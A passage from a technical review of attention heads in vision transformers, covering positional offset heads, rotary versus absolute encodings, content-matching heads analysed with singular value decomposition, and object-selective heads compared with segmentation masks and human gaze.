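−α‖δ − Δ‖²

where δ is the displacement from the current pixel to the pixel it reads, Δ is the head's target, and α controls how sharply the head focuses. Multiplying this out gives

−α‖δ‖² + 2α Δ·δ − α‖Δ‖²

The last term is the same for every pixel, so the softmax cancels it. The remaining terms are the dot product of a vector the head can learn, −α(1, −2Δ₁, −2Δ₂), and a fixed vector describing the displacement, (‖δ‖², δ₁, δ₂), so three dimensions are enough.

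With α = 2, the target scores 0 and its exponential is 1. Each of the four pixels next to it scores −2, which gives 0.135, and each of the four diagonal neighbours scores −4, which gives 0.018. Over a large grid the exponentials add up to 1.616, so the target receives 1/1.616, or about 62% of the attention. The share grows quickly with α:

| α | Target | Four adjacent pixels | Four diagonal pixels |
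|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.8% | 46.8% | 17.2% |
| 2 | 61.9% | 33.5% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 97.4% | 2.6% | under 0.1% |

The target's share reaches 100% only in the limit, but the heads don't have to be perfectly sharp. Cordonnier and colleagues also proved a more general version, which requires only that weighted sums of the heads' attention patterns can reproduce attention to each single pixel. For example, if one head gives two pixels weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8, then multiplying the first pattern by four, subtracting the second, and dividing the result by three gives exactly (1, 0). The value and output matrices can perform this calculation, so a set of blurred offset heads can produce the same output as a set of sharp ones.

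### From pixels to patches

Vision transformers usually read patches, and a kernel centred near the edge of a patch extends into the next one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?*, extended the theorem to this case. For a K×K kernel and patches P pixels wide, their construction needs

(2⌈(K − 1)/(2P)⌉ + 1)²

heads, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 16-pixel patches and a 3×3, 5×5 or 7×7 kernel, the fraction rounds up to 1 and the answer is nine. The heads gather the current patch and its eight neighbours, and the output matrix then applies the kernel to the pixels inside them. With single pixels as tokens, a 5×5 kernel needs 25 heads.

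They also proved that eight heads are not enough to express every such convolution. With pixels as inputs, each head contributes one attention pattern multiplied by one set of weights, so the combined kernel of N heads has a rank of at most N. A general 3×3 kernel can have a rank of nine, so it needs nine heads. Simpler kernels need fewer. For example, two heads can produce a kernel that only subtracts the left-hand pixel from the right-hand one, because it has two nonzero cells.

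A standard ViT-B layer can't express every convolution, even though its 12 heads are enough to cover all nine displacements. The theorem for patches also requires each head to be at least as wide as the token it reads, but a ViT-B head has 64 dimensions and the token has 768. Each head can therefore pass on only part of a neighbouring token's content.

The construction also doesn't cover models that only add an absolute position embedding to the tokens, because their scores have no separate term for displacement. Such models can still come close. Suppose that two of the numbers in the embedding for column m are cos(θm) and sin(θm). If the head's query and key matrices together rotate this pair by the right angle, the position part of the score between columns m and n is

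cos(θ(n − m − Δ))

which is highest when n = m + Δ. Adding several frequencies sharpens the peak at that displacement. The head then behaves like an offset head as long as the position part of the score outweighs the parts that involve content. This would explain how models with absolute embeddings can have offset heads even though the theorem doesn't apply to them.

Some researchers have used the link with convolution to design or train models. *ConViT* (2021) replaces some of a vision transformer's attention layers with positional ones that can start training as convolutions. Li and colleagues first trained a version of the transformer with convolutional layers, then used their construction to convert those layers into attention layers, and continued training on the same data. When data was scarce, this worked much better than starting from random weights.

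That result is evidence on whether early local heads improve accuracy or only accompany it. Accuracy rose with the same amount of data, which suggests that a local starting point helps. But the transformer also inherited the weights that the convolutional layers had learned, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the attention pattern.

### What trained heads do

A layer that can express a convolution won't necessarily learn one, so Cordonnier and colleagues tested this by training models with six layers of nine heads on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. In one version, each head used the score above and learned its own Δ and α. The heads' targets started at random positions, and after training, those in the fourth layer formed a grid around the current pixel. Targets in the first two layers were close to that pixel, while later layers also had targets further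 away. This model reached 93.8% accuracy, the same as a small ResNet.

The design forces every head in that version to attend to a blob at a fixed displacement, so the grid is partly built in. In a stronger test, the model learned a vector for every row and column displacement, and content could also affect the score. In attention maps averaged over 100 images, some heads in layers 2 and 3 still attended to one pixel at a fixed displacement from the current pixel, while others relied more on content. Offset heads can therefore develop without being built in. Cordonnier and colleagues reported that this version was harder to train, and its accuracy was lower, at 87.1%.

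### Are offset heads necessary?

Walmer and colleagues went further and called offset heads "absolutely necessary". They noted that convolution has a built-in way to check whether two features are side by side in a particular arrangement, whereas a vision transformer has to learn one. Soft local heads can detect that a feature is nearby but not in which direction.

The general version of the convolution theorem supports this for a single layer of purely positional heads. Any weighted sum of symmetrical attention patterns is also symmetrical, so soft local heads cannot reproduce attention to the left-hand neighbour alone, however many there are, and at least one head has to favour a direction.

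In a whole transformer, an MLP can also combine content and position within one token, producing a feature such as "vertical edge in column 5". A later head with a symmetrical pattern can then collect that feature from nearby tokens without losing its original position. The pixels within each 16×16-pixel patch are in a fixed arrangement, so the model can detect much of the local direction in an image before any attention is applied.

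Finding offset heads in all 20 models doesn't rule out these alternatives. The models share nearly the same architecture and all learned from photographs, so training may find the same convenient solution each time. To show that the heads are necessary, researchers would have to prevent them from forming, or remove them, and find that the model could not compensate.

The closest existing evidence suggests that offset heads are not strictly necessary. A transformer with no position information can't have them, because shuffling its input patches only shuffles its outputs. Yet in the comparison by Dosovitskiy and colleagues described earlier, training without position information lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points. Accuracy could drop more on tasks that depend more on spatial arrangement.

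Cordonnier and colleagues offer less direct evidence from a variant of their CIFAR-10 model. They removed 15 of its 54 heads, which left five of the six layers with fewer than the nine heads needed for a full 3×3 kernel. Accuracy fell slightly, then recovered after a few more epochs of training. This shows that the model didn't need a complete set of nine in every layer. But the removed heads attended to very thin stripes or to everything equally, so the result provides little evidence about heads with a clear offset.

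The pixel transformer that Nguyen and colleagues trained isn't a counterexample either, because it could learn offset heads through its learned position embeddings.

The evidence supports the weaker claim that offset heads are useful and that training reliably produces them. A better test would compare the damage from removing a trained model's offset heads with the damage from removing the same number of soft heads in the same layers. Training a model with a penalty on asymmetrical attention would show whether it could learn to do without offset heads.

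### Absolute and rotary encodings

Heads can attend by position only if the model gives them position information. Mannes and colleagues found that models with absolute encodings represent position differently from models with rotary encodings. In models with absolute encodings, position is mostly stored in the tokens. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each token as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, on tokens taken after the second layer. In a ViT-B trained with labels, 20 of the 3,840 features responded to particular rows or columns, most of them to a band of one or two. Setting these 20 features to zero removed most of the spatial structure, which didn't return in later layers.

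To test whether the classifier uses these features, the researchers swapped them between patches. Accuracy fell by at most 0.7 percentage points when the features came from the same position in another image, but by 24 to 31 points more when they came from a different position in the same image. The classifier therefore relies on the position that the features encode.

The autoencoder found no comparable features in rotary models, though it was less reliable on them. In these models, half of each head's rotations depend on a patch's row and half on its column. When the researchers switched off the row rotations in every layer, a linear classifier could no longer predict a patch's row from its token, but it could still predict the column.

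Rotations encode only the displacement between patches, yet a patch's absolute row or column can sometimes be read. After four layers, it could be read for 95–100% of patches at the image's border but only 14–56% of those in the interior. Mannes and colleagues concluded that rotary models take absolute position from the border. Offset heads may be one way they do this. A head that normally attends to the left has no patches to attend to in that direction at the left edge, so its output is different for the patches there.

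Rotary models can also restore position after losing it. As described earlier, much of their spatial structure returns when rotations are off in the first six layers and on in the last six. Mannes and colleagues used this recovery to define two roles:

- A *rebuilder* is a head whose rotations matter most for this recovery. The test keeps them off in the last six layers while the other heads' rotations return.
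- A *carrier* is a head whose rotations matter most in the otherwise intact model. The test switches them off in every layer and measures the spatial structure after four layers.

In both definitions, "head" means the same head number across several layers. "Head 6" in the last six layers is six heads that share no weights, and one of them could cause the whole effect.

Several of these groups mostly restored one axis. In one rotary ViT-B, keeping head 6's rotations off lowered the accuracy of reading a patch's row by 5.2 points and its column by only 0.1. In DINOv3, keeping head 2's rotations off lowered row accuracy by 0.9 points and column accuracy by 9.3. The top rebuilder also mattered most for image classification during recovery. Keeping its rotations off lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 7.6 points in the three models that could be tested. In the intact models, however, removing its rotations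 lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.2 points, and in each model removing at least one other head's rotations lowered it more. A group's ability to rebuild position after damage is therefore weak evidence of its usual importance.

The top rebuilders generally ranked low as carriers, but this may not reflect a division of labour, because the two rankings depend on different sets of weights. The carrier score depends on heads in the first four layers, and the rebuilder score on heads in the last six. When Mannes and colleagues measured carrying at the last layer instead, head 6 of that ViT-B rose from eleventh to second.

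In all four models, the top two rebuilders had a shorter mean attention distance and lower entropy than the top two carriers. The difference in distance ranged from 0.05 to 0.87 patches. Excluding heads on both lists left only one or two in each group, so the researchers reported the direction of the differences without testing their significance. They added that these statistics don't explain what the rebuilding heads compute. Switching off rotations in one head of one layer at a time, and drawing aligned maps for the heads that matter, would show whether any of them are offset heads.

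## Heads that attend by visual content

The term cᵢᵀMcⱼ, one of the four in a first-layer attention score, depends only on the content of the two patches, so its value is the same wherever they lie in the image. In a content head, terms like this one dominate, so attention depends mainly on what the patches show.

The query-key matrix M determines which features the head compares. The head can't compare everything about two patches, because queries and keys have far fewer dimensions than tokens.

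### A head that compares brightness

Suppose one direction g in the space of tokens codes brightness, so that the dot product of g with a token gives b, which runs from −1 for black to 1 for white. If the head's matrix responds only to that direction, the score between patches i and j can be 2bᵢbⱼ. For an image with four patches, the softmax gives these weights:

| Query patch | White (1) | Light grey (0.5) | Mid-grey (0) | Black (−1) |
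|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Light grey | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Mid-grey | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Black | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.83 |

If two patches swap places, their attention weights move with them. White and black patches attend mostly to themselves, but the light grey patch attends more to the white patch than to itself, because a dot product grows with the size of b as well as with agreement. The head therefore separates bright patches from dark ones but does not match patches of equal brightness.

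A head that matches equal brightness needs a score such as

−2(bᵢ − bⱼ)² = 4bᵢbⱼ − 2bⱼ² − 2bᵢ²

The last term is the same for every key, so the softmax cancels it. The middle term requires the token to contain b² as well as b, and an earlier MLP could compute b². With this score, the light grey patch gives 45% of its attention to itself, 27% each to the white and mid-grey patches, and under 1% to the black one.

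Hue is easier to match because hues form a circle. If a token stores its hue angle h as the pair (cos h, sin h), the dot product of two such pairs is cos(hᵢ − hⱼ), which is highest when the hues are identical. This also works for stripe orientation if the angle is doubled, since stripes look the same after half a turn.

### Hue, brightness and orientation in ViT-32

To look for heads of this kind, Yeh and colleagues gave ViT-32 synthetic images of colour gradients and black-to-white gradients in all orientations, then browsed their joint plots of queries and keys for the model's 144 heads. One head arranged the black-and-white patches by brightness, and another arranged the colourful patches by hue. Similar patches were close together in the plots regardless of their position in the images, and the attention maps also matched similar patches.

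They then tested images of wave patterns that varied in spatial frequency (how closely the stripes are spaced) and orientation. For one head, the plot arranged the patches by frequency along one axis and by orientation along the other. In images of concentric circles, patches attended to others with similar curvature, which supports the idea that the head matches orientation.

The evidence comes from three heads in one model, in plots limited to 10 images per head. The researchers found the heads by eye, so the result gives no estimate of how many others behave the same way. They also didn't test how removing the heads affects the model. Varying hue, brightness and stripe pattern independently within the same images would help, since a head that matches general appearance could also sort patches by whichever property varies.

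Later work has not settled how common such heads are. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to track features such as orientation selectivity during training. They wrote that the mechanism by which vision transformers encode low-level features was still unclear.

One of the experts Yeh and colleagues interviewed, a doctoral student in vision science, was more curious about heads that don't attend to similar patches. Finding these heads requires a method that doesn't start from the similarity between patches.

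### Splitting the query-key matrix into paired directions

Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, used singular value decomposition, which rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces. For a head's query-key matrix, it gives

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

with up to 64 pieces in a ViT-B head. Each piece, or mode, has a query direction u, a key direction v and a strength σ, which is never negative. The query directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the key directions. Leaving aside the division by √d, the score between two tokens becomes

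xᵢᵀMxⱼ = Σₙ σₙ (xᵢ · uₙ)(vₙ · xⱼ)

A mode raises the score when the query token contains the feature u and the key token contains the feature v. The brightness head above has one mode, with u and v both equal to g. If v were −g, bright patches would attend to dark ones, and if v represented redness, they would attend to red ones.

The individual numbers in a query or key have no such fixed meaning. If we transform all the queries by an invertible matrix and apply the compensating transformation to the keys, every attention score stays the same. M also stays the same, and so do its modes. If two modes have the same strength, however, they are not unique, because rotating both pairs of directions together gives an equally valid decomposition. A mode is therefore safer to interpret when its strength differs clearly from that of every other mode.

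The cosine of the angle between u and v measures whether a mode links similar features. It is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Pan and colleagues averaged the cosines over a head's modes, weighted by strength:

average cosine = Σₙ σₙ cosₙ / Σₙ σₙ

For example, suppose the directions for brightness, stripes and redness are at right angles to one another. A head with a brightness-to-brightness mode of strength 3 and a stripes-to-redness mode of strength 1 then has an average cosine of (3 × 1 + 1 × 0)/4 = 0.75. The numerator always equals the sum of the diagonal entries of M, so rotating modes of equal strength doesn't change the average.

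An average cosine near 0 means that the head has no general preference for similar tokens, while a preference for dissimilar tokens requires a negative value. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are almost at right angles, and the stripes-to-redness mode makes a patch that is both striped and red attend to itself.

### Similar and dissimilar patches across layers

Pan and colleagues analysed 16 models from six families: the original ViT, CLIP, DINO, DeiT, SimMIM and I-JEPA. DeiT learns partly by imitating another network, SimMIM predicts the pixels of hidden patches, and I-JEPA predicts internal representations of hidden regions.

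The researchers began with attention maps on 2,001 images, each showing a group of similar objects and one object that differs from them. For every image, they picked one patch on the odd object and one on the others, then measured how much attention each patch gave to its own category, the other category and the background. In most models, patches in early layers attended mainly to their own category, and attention to the background or to different objects gradually rose in deeper layers. In SimMIM, same-category attention instead increased in later layers, but this trend disappeared in a version fine-tuned to classify images.

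Distance alone could produce much of this result. Nearby patches usually belong to the same object, so a soft local head gives most of its attention to one object without comparing any content. A head that attends evenly to all patches gives most of its attention to the background when the background fills most of the image. Since attention generally reaches further in late layers, the measured shift would appear even if no head matched patches by appearance. SimMIM also fits this explanation, because earlier work found its attention more local.

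The singular modes provide more direct evidence because they come from the weights and don't depend on where objects lie in a photograph. The average cosine was high in early layers and fell with depth, reaching 0 in the middle layers of some models. It rose again in the last few layers of the pretrained SimMIM, the DINO and DeiT models, and the largest ViTs.

Pan and colleagues suggested that the last layers reflect the training target most because they are closest to it. Filling in hidden patches may require tokens to be consistent with one another, while classification draws on different parts of the scene. Fine-tuning SimMIM for classification removed the late rise, which supports this explanation. The explanation fits the other models less well. I-JEPA trains without labels, but its encoder shows no late rise, and the largest ViTs do show one. The researchers noted that I-JEPA's separate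 prediction network has high cosines throughout, so the effect of its training objective may appear there instead.

Another complication is that tokens in these models tend to point in somewhat similar directions even when they come from different images. When Pan and colleagues subtracted this baseline similarity, the trend across layers remained, but the preference for similar tokens weakened.

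To see what the modes represent, they found the ImageNet images that produced the highest scores for each mode and coloured the patches that matched its query and key directions. Early modes mostly represented colour or texture, and sometimes position. Later ones in a DINO ViT-B/16 included these pairs:

| Layer, head, mode | Query region | Key region |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 4, 1 | Animal's face | Eyes, nose and mouth |
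| 7, 7, 9 | Lower part of a car | Upper part and wheels |
| 8, 9, 2 | Fish or other object held in a hand | The person |
| 10, 10, 1 | Background | Food |

Information flows from the key region to the query region. In the third example, Pan and colleagues suggested that the fish tokens could gain the attribute of being held. They didn't analyse the value matrices, so the modes show which patches the head connects but not what it passes between them. The images also produce unusually strong responses, and a mode may look less tidy on ordinary images.

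They checked the overall pattern on ADE20K, a dataset of scenes with labelled objects. For each mode, they took the five images with the strongest response and checked whether the query and key directions picked out the same object. The two directions were more likely to do so in early layers than in late ones, although this varied a lot between models.

These results broaden what counts as a content head. A search for heads that group similar patches would miss a head that connects a fish to the person holding it, even though that head depends on visual content as much as one that matches hues.

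### Separating content from position in deeper layers

A high cosine doesn't prove that a mode compares visual content. If both of its directions encode the top of the image, patches there attend to one another regardless of what they show. Similarly, if the self-attending head that Yeh and colleagues found had identical query and key matrices, every mode would have a cosine of exactly 1, whether the head distinguished patches by content or by position.

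*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates position from content before applying the singular modes. The method takes the tokens at a given layer for many images and divides each into three parts. The first is the average over all tokens. The second, position, is the average of the tokens at that place in the grid, minus the overall average. The third, content, is whatever remains.

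For example, suppose a token is a single number and there are two images with two patches each:

| | Top patch | Bottom patch |
|---|---|---|
| Image A | 9 | 3 |
| Image B | 5 | 3 |

The overall average is 5. The top patch averages 7, so its position part is 2. The bottom patch averages 3, so its position part is −2. The top patch is 5 + 2 + 2 in image A and 5 + 2 − 2 in image B, so its content part is 2 in A and −2 in B. The bottom patch has a content part of 0 in both images.

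In a real model, the researchers project each part of the token onto a head's query and key directions. Three parts on the query side and three on the key side give nine kinds of interaction. They count position-to-content and content-to-position as one kind, and do the same for the other mixed pairs, which leaves six. Three don't involve the overall average: content–content, content–position and position–position. The energy of an interaction is the squared size of what it adds to the scores before the softmax.

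The researchers applied this to all 12 layers of a ViT-B/16 trained on labels and of DINOv2-B/14, a successor to DINO with 14-pixel patches and register tokens, using 5,000 ImageNet images. Content–content interactions had the most energy, followed by content–position interactions. Together they made up most of the energy in both models, especially in deeper layers. In every layer, content–position interactions had a larger share of the energy in DINOv2 than in the label-trained model. The paper plots these shares by layer but gives no percentages.

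Each share combines all 12 heads in a layer, so a layer whose total is mostly content can still contain a few strongly positional heads, such as the offset heads found in early layers.

The decomposition also supports the trend that Pan and colleagues found. In both models, the paired directions were closely aligned in early layers and nearly perpendicular in deep ones. The label-trained ViT also had modes with negative cosines, which do link opposite features.

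### How clean the separation is

A linear classifier could recover a patch's position almost perfectly from whole tokens in early layers, and about 20% of the time in the deepest. It did no better than chance from the content part alone. The researchers treated the chance-level result as validation, but their method nearly guarantees it. They computed the content part by subtracting the average token at each position, so its average is zero at every position. If a linear classifier trains on the same images that supplied the averages, it does best by ignoring its input. Position could still affect how widely the content part varies, which a nonlinear classifier might detect.

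The split can err in both directions. Photographs often have sky at the top, so the average top-row token contains some sky, which the method counts as position. A feature such as "vertical edge in column 5" varies from image to image, so the method counts that variation as content even though it also encodes position. The finding that content dominates therefore applies to content in this statistical sense.

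Energy is also an imperfect measure of how much an interaction affects attention. An interaction between the query's content and the average key has energy, but it adds the same amount to every key's score, so the softmax cancels it. Merging the two directions of a mixed interaction also hides a difference between heads. A head in which patches showing a face attend to the top row would count as content–position, and so would one in which patches in the top row attend to faces.

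Still, the results suggest why positional heads are concentrated in the early layers of some models. In the label-trained ViT, the position parts of the tokens had collapsed from a two-dimensional grid to something close to a line by layer 5. Later heads would have trouble picking out the patch to the left when the tokens no longer represent rows and columns separately. DINOv2 kept a two-dimensional grid throughout, so its deeper heads had more position information available.

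### A scale from position to content

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* reports that heads in both models differentiate into content–content, content–position and position–position operators. Individual modes specialise too, and most of the 9,216 in each model lie close to one corner of a triangle whose corners represent position, content and the overall average. But according to the appendix, the fine-grained specialisation appears in modes rather than whole heads, and different modes within one head support different interactions.

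The triangle may also exaggerate how pure the modes are. The appendix describes dividing each mode's energy by the head's total for that type of interaction. Suppose a head has two modes, with content energies of 90 and 10 and position energies of 0 and 1. After division, the second mode has a content energy of 0.1 and a position energy of 1. If the plots use these divided energies, as the description implies, this mode would lie near the position corner, although ten of its original eleven units of energy are content.

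That a head can combine both doesn't depend on the plots. It follows from the attention score, because position and content terms add up. Suppose a head adds 2 to the score of the patch immediately to the left and 2 to the score of any patch as bright as the query patch. The query patch is bright, the image also contains a distant bright patch and a dark patch to the right, and the head ignores everything else:

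| Left-hand patch | Attention to left | Attention to distant bright patch | Attention to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Dark | 46.8% | 46.8% | 6.3% |

If both cases are equally common, the left-hand patch receives about 67% of the attention on average, and an aligned map would show a clear offset head. But changing only that patch's brightness cuts its share almost in half, and a test with brightness gradients would show a head that matches brightness.

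A single mode can also combine position and content. If its query direction represents a face and its key direction represents the lower part of the image, patches showing faces attend downward. The mode depends on both kinds of information, so shuffling the patches' content would disrupt it even though it always directs attention downward.

"Positional" and "content" are therefore best treated as the two ends of a scale. A head's place on it could be measured by its position–position energy as a share of the total energy in the three interactions that exclude the overall average. But an intermediate value could come from separate position and content modes or from modes that combine the two, so the content–position share is also needed to tell these cases apart.

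A head's strongest mode may not represent its other modes. In the label-trained ViT, a few modes carry most of the interaction energy, so describing them describes much of the head. DINOv2 spreads its energy over many more modes, including weak ones that increasingly carry content in deeper layers, so a label based on the strongest mode would leave out more of what a DINOv2 head responds to.

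## Heads that select objects, parts or background

An object-selective head has an attention map that covers an object, part of an object or the background. Other heads can compare patches by colour, texture or shape without selecting anything a person would name. Researchers usually look for object-selective heads by examining the attention of the CLS token, which the distance and offset measures leave out. This attention shows which regions a head uses for the model's summary of the image.

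### From an attention map to a mask

Caron and colleagues found that CLS attention maps in DINO's last layer outlined objects, even though the model had trained without labels or outlines. To measure this, they turned the maps into masks by keeping the most attended patches that together hold 60% of the attention. They then compared the masks with outlines that people had drawn for PASCAL VOC 2012, a dataset of photographs with labelled objects. The score is the Jaccard similarity, also called intersection over union or IoU:

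IoU = area in both the mask and the object / area in either

For example, suppose an image has ten patches with attention weights of 0.26, 0.20, 0.16, 0.10, 0.07, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03, and the object covers the first, second, fourth and fifth. The first three patches hold 62% of the attention, so they form the mask. Two of them lie on the object, and the mask and object together cover five patches, so the IoU is 2/5, or 0.40. With a threshold of 80%, the mask would contain the first six patches and the IoU would rise to 4/6, or 0.67.

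Caron and colleagues tested ViT-S, a smaller model with six heads per layer, with 16-pixel and 8-pixel patches:

| Training | IoU, 16-pixel patches | IoU, 8-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 22.0% | 21.8% |
| Labels | 27.3% | 23.7% |
| DINO | 45.9% | 44.7% |

The untrained network scores well above zero because any large mask overlaps the object by chance. If a mask covers 60% of the image and an unrelated object covers 25%, they share about 15% of the image and together cover 70%. Their IoU is then 0.21. The label-trained model with 8-pixel patches was therefore barely better than chance, while DINO scored about twice as high as the untrained network.

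The paper's appendix gives the same three scores for 16-pixel patches but describes a threshold of 80%. A different threshold would almost certainly change the scores, so one of the two descriptions is probably a mistake. The appendix also shows the effect in MoCo-v2, BYOL and SwAV, which, like DINO, train a model to agree across views of an image. They scored between 46.3% and 47.8%.

IoU with a whole object is a poor test for heads that select parts. Suppose an animal covers 40 patches and a head puts 60% of its attention on the eight patches that show the face. A mask of those eight patches lies entirely on the animal, but its IoU is 8/40, or 0.20, which is lower than the untrained network's average.

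Caron and colleagues also drew the attention maps of several last-layer heads over the same image. Different heads attended to different objects or parts, including a small flag and some partly hidden bushes. The maps show that heads divide up some images between them, but not that the head that selected the flag would select flags in other images.

### Choosing the best head

The masks that Caron and colleagues showed came from the best head of each model. Choosing heads this way can raise a score even when no head is better than the others. Suppose each head's IoU averages 0.30 across images, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the scores are independent and roughly normal, choosing the best of six heads for each image gives an average of 0.43, and the best of 12 gives 0.46.

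Choosing one head for the whole dataset mostly avoids this problem, because chance differences even out over thousands of images. But the result still describes the best head, which may not be typical. Caron and colleagues' caption doesn't specify which kind of choice they made. Their label-trained and DINO models had the same number of heads, so both could benefit from selecting the best one. A model whose heads differ more benefits more, so part of the gap could reflect variety among DINO's heads. A better method would choose the head on one set of images, score it on another, and report the remaining heads' scores too.

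Another solution is to average the maps of all the heads. Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, did this for the last layer of four publicly available large models, and counted every patch with above-average attention as part of the object. They used PASCAL VOC and ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlines:

| Model | Mean IoU, ImageNet-Segmentation | Mean IoU, PASCAL VOC |
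|---|---|---|
| DeiT III (labels) | 38.2% | 38.0% |
| CLIP | 47.1% | 45.4% |
| DINOv2 | 52.4% | 52.8% |
| DINOv2 with registers | 53.7% | 55.5% |

These scores aren't comparable with those of Caron and colleagues, because the masks come from a different procedure. But self-supervised models score higher in both comparisons, so their advantage doesn't depend on picking a favourable head. The training data could still contribute to this advantage, since DeiT III was trained on ImageNet alone and DINOv2 on 142 million images.

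### Overlap from layer to layer

Walmer and colleagues applied the 60% threshold to every layer of their six ViT-B/16 models. They used 5,294 images from PartImageNet, a dataset with outlines of objects and their parts, and plotted the score of the best head in each layer.

In all six models, overlap with the object levelled off around layers 3 to 6, where patches attend over relatively short distances. The two findings are compatible because they describe different tokens. Within one head, each patch can attend mostly to its neighbours while the CLS token attends to a whole object.

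In the label-trained and CLIP models, overlap fell around the middle of the network, and many late heads attend to the same few arbitrary patches. MoCo, MAE and BEiT had heads with overlap comparable to DINO's. This is more surprising for MAE and BEiT, because their training gives the CLS token no target of its own.

Walmer and colleagues also made masks from the average attention of all the patch tokens. These were about as good as the masks from the CLS token, and in CLIP's final layer their overlap with the object rose sharply. CLIP's late layers therefore still contain a map of where objects are, but it is in the patch tokens' attention rather than the CLS token's.

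The pattern was much the same on 5,000 images from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, and in the wider set of 20 models. The main exception was the CLIP model with 32-pixel patches, whose late CLS maps matched objects much better than those of other CLIP models.

Walmer and colleagues concluded that the models already separate objects from their background by the middle layers, but the test shows only that each layer has at least one head that does so. In BEiT, for example, the best heads overlapped well with objects, but the first head of the last layer produced maps for ten images that did not follow the objects well.

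Larger models usually had slightly higher overlap, but they also had more heads to choose from. When Nozawa and colleagues averaged all the heads in public DINOv2 models with registers, the Base model scored higher than the Large model on ImageNet-Segmentation, with a mean IoU of 65.6% compared with 53.7%. Heads that ignore the object count toward an average but not toward a best-head score, so the two methods can rank the same models differently.

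### Comparing attention with human gaze

In *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025) compared where heads attend with where people look. They trained 36 ViT-S models on the same ImageNet photographs, six separately for each combination of depth (4, 8 or 12 layers) and training method (labels or DINO).

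The main gaze data came from an earlier experiment in which 104 people watched a 77-second video of 12 clips from films and television. Half had autism and half had typical development, with 27 adults and 25 children in each group. The researchers gave the video to the models one frame at a time. They enlarged each head's CLS attention map to the size of the frame, blurred it slightly, and treated its highest point as the head's gaze position.

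They compared two gaze records by taking the distance between the two positions at each moment, then the median of those distances over the video. They used these medians to place the people in a 32-dimensional space, where those who looked at the same things at the same times were close together. They then placed each head in this space according to its distance from every person. A head's gaze distance is how far it lies from the centre of the human group.

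The researchers compared the five best heads of each model with the adults who had typical development. Only the 12-layer DINO models had gaze distances that did not differ significantly from those of the adults (p = 0.10), though this doesn't prove that the two are the same. The deeper models again had an advantage, since their five best heads came from 72 in a 12-layer model but from 24 in a 4-layer one. That advantage can't explain the effect of the training objective, because label-trained and DINO models of the same depth had the same number of heads. Label-trained models had larger gaze distances in all nine comparisons with DINO models.

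In the 12-layer DINO models, the median gaze distance fell until layers 8 and 9 and then rose. Those layers were therefore more similar to human gaze than the last layer, which Caron and colleagues used for their masks.

The researchers repeated the comparison with recordings of 63 adults who had watched some of 200 film clips. The results for drama were similar. DINO's heads matched human gaze less well in cartoons, and even less well in nature films without human characters.

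Reducing an attention map to its highest point works less well for heads that attend broadly. If a head attends almost evenly to a whole body, a tiny change in weight can move the peak from the shoulder to the knee. A large gaze distance can therefore come from a broad map as well as from attention to the wrong object.

### Three clusters of heads

Yamamoto and colleagues then grouped the heads by comparing their whole attention maps, without using the gaze data. They took the layers whose attention was most similar to human gaze, which were layers 7 and 8 of the six 8-layer DINO models and layers 9 and 10 of the six 12-layer ones. With six heads per layer, this gave 144 heads.

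For every pair of heads, they measured the cosine similarity between the two maps in each video frame and averaged it over the frames. They fed the results into a hierarchical clustering algorithm, which starts with single heads and repeatedly joins the most similar groups. Of the 24 statistical criteria they used to choose the number of groups, more favoured three than any other number:

| Cluster | Heads | Share | Usual focus | Gaze distance |
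|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 24 | 17% | Centre of a figure, often the main character's face | Smallest |
| G2 | 92 | 64% | Whole figures, with sharp outlines | Intermediate |
| G3 | 28 | 19% | Background, including the edges of walls and ceilings | Largest |

The paper's abstract rounds these shares to 20%, 60% and 20%. The shares describe the two chosen layers of each model, where an average of two heads out of 12 belonged to G1. Early layers or models trained differently could have other proportions.

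The gaze data provide some independent support for the first cluster. In layers 9 and 10, the heads' distances from human gaze also fell into two separate groups, and the smaller group contained most of the closest heads.

The same division appeared in still photographs of animals. G1 heads attended to the face, G2 heads to the whole body and G3 heads to the surroundings. The examples included a cat, an elephant, a goldfish, a Komodo dragon and a rhinoceros beetle.

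The clusters help to explain why some heads have a higher IoU than others. Heads from all three clusters can separate an animal from its background, but only a G2 head can score highly against the outline of the whole animal. A G1 head can score poorly because its mask covers only the face, and a G3 head can score poorly because it selects everything except the animal.

### A named part or whatever stands out?

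A head that selects the most noticeable point in each image would often select a face. To call a head a face head, one has to show that it prefers faces for some reason other than their prominence.

Yamamoto and colleagues measured how much of the time each head's gaze position was on a face, using 571 video frames in which they had marked the eyes, mouth, nose, ears and hands. The score for a target fell gradually with distance, from 1 at the target to 0.61 at 30 pixels and 0.14 at 60 pixels. The adults and children in this comparison had typical development:

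| Target | G1 heads | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 42% | 43% | 26% |
| Mouth | 32% | 12% | 19% |
| Whole face | 92% | 65% | 66% |

These figures are medians. G1 heads attended to faces even more than people did, and they also preferred faces in 875 photographs of animals, where the median was 85%. The difference between eyes and mouth is less certain because the patches were 16 pixels wide and the researchers blurred the maps over 32 pixels, so the peak may not separate the eyes from the mouth in a small face.

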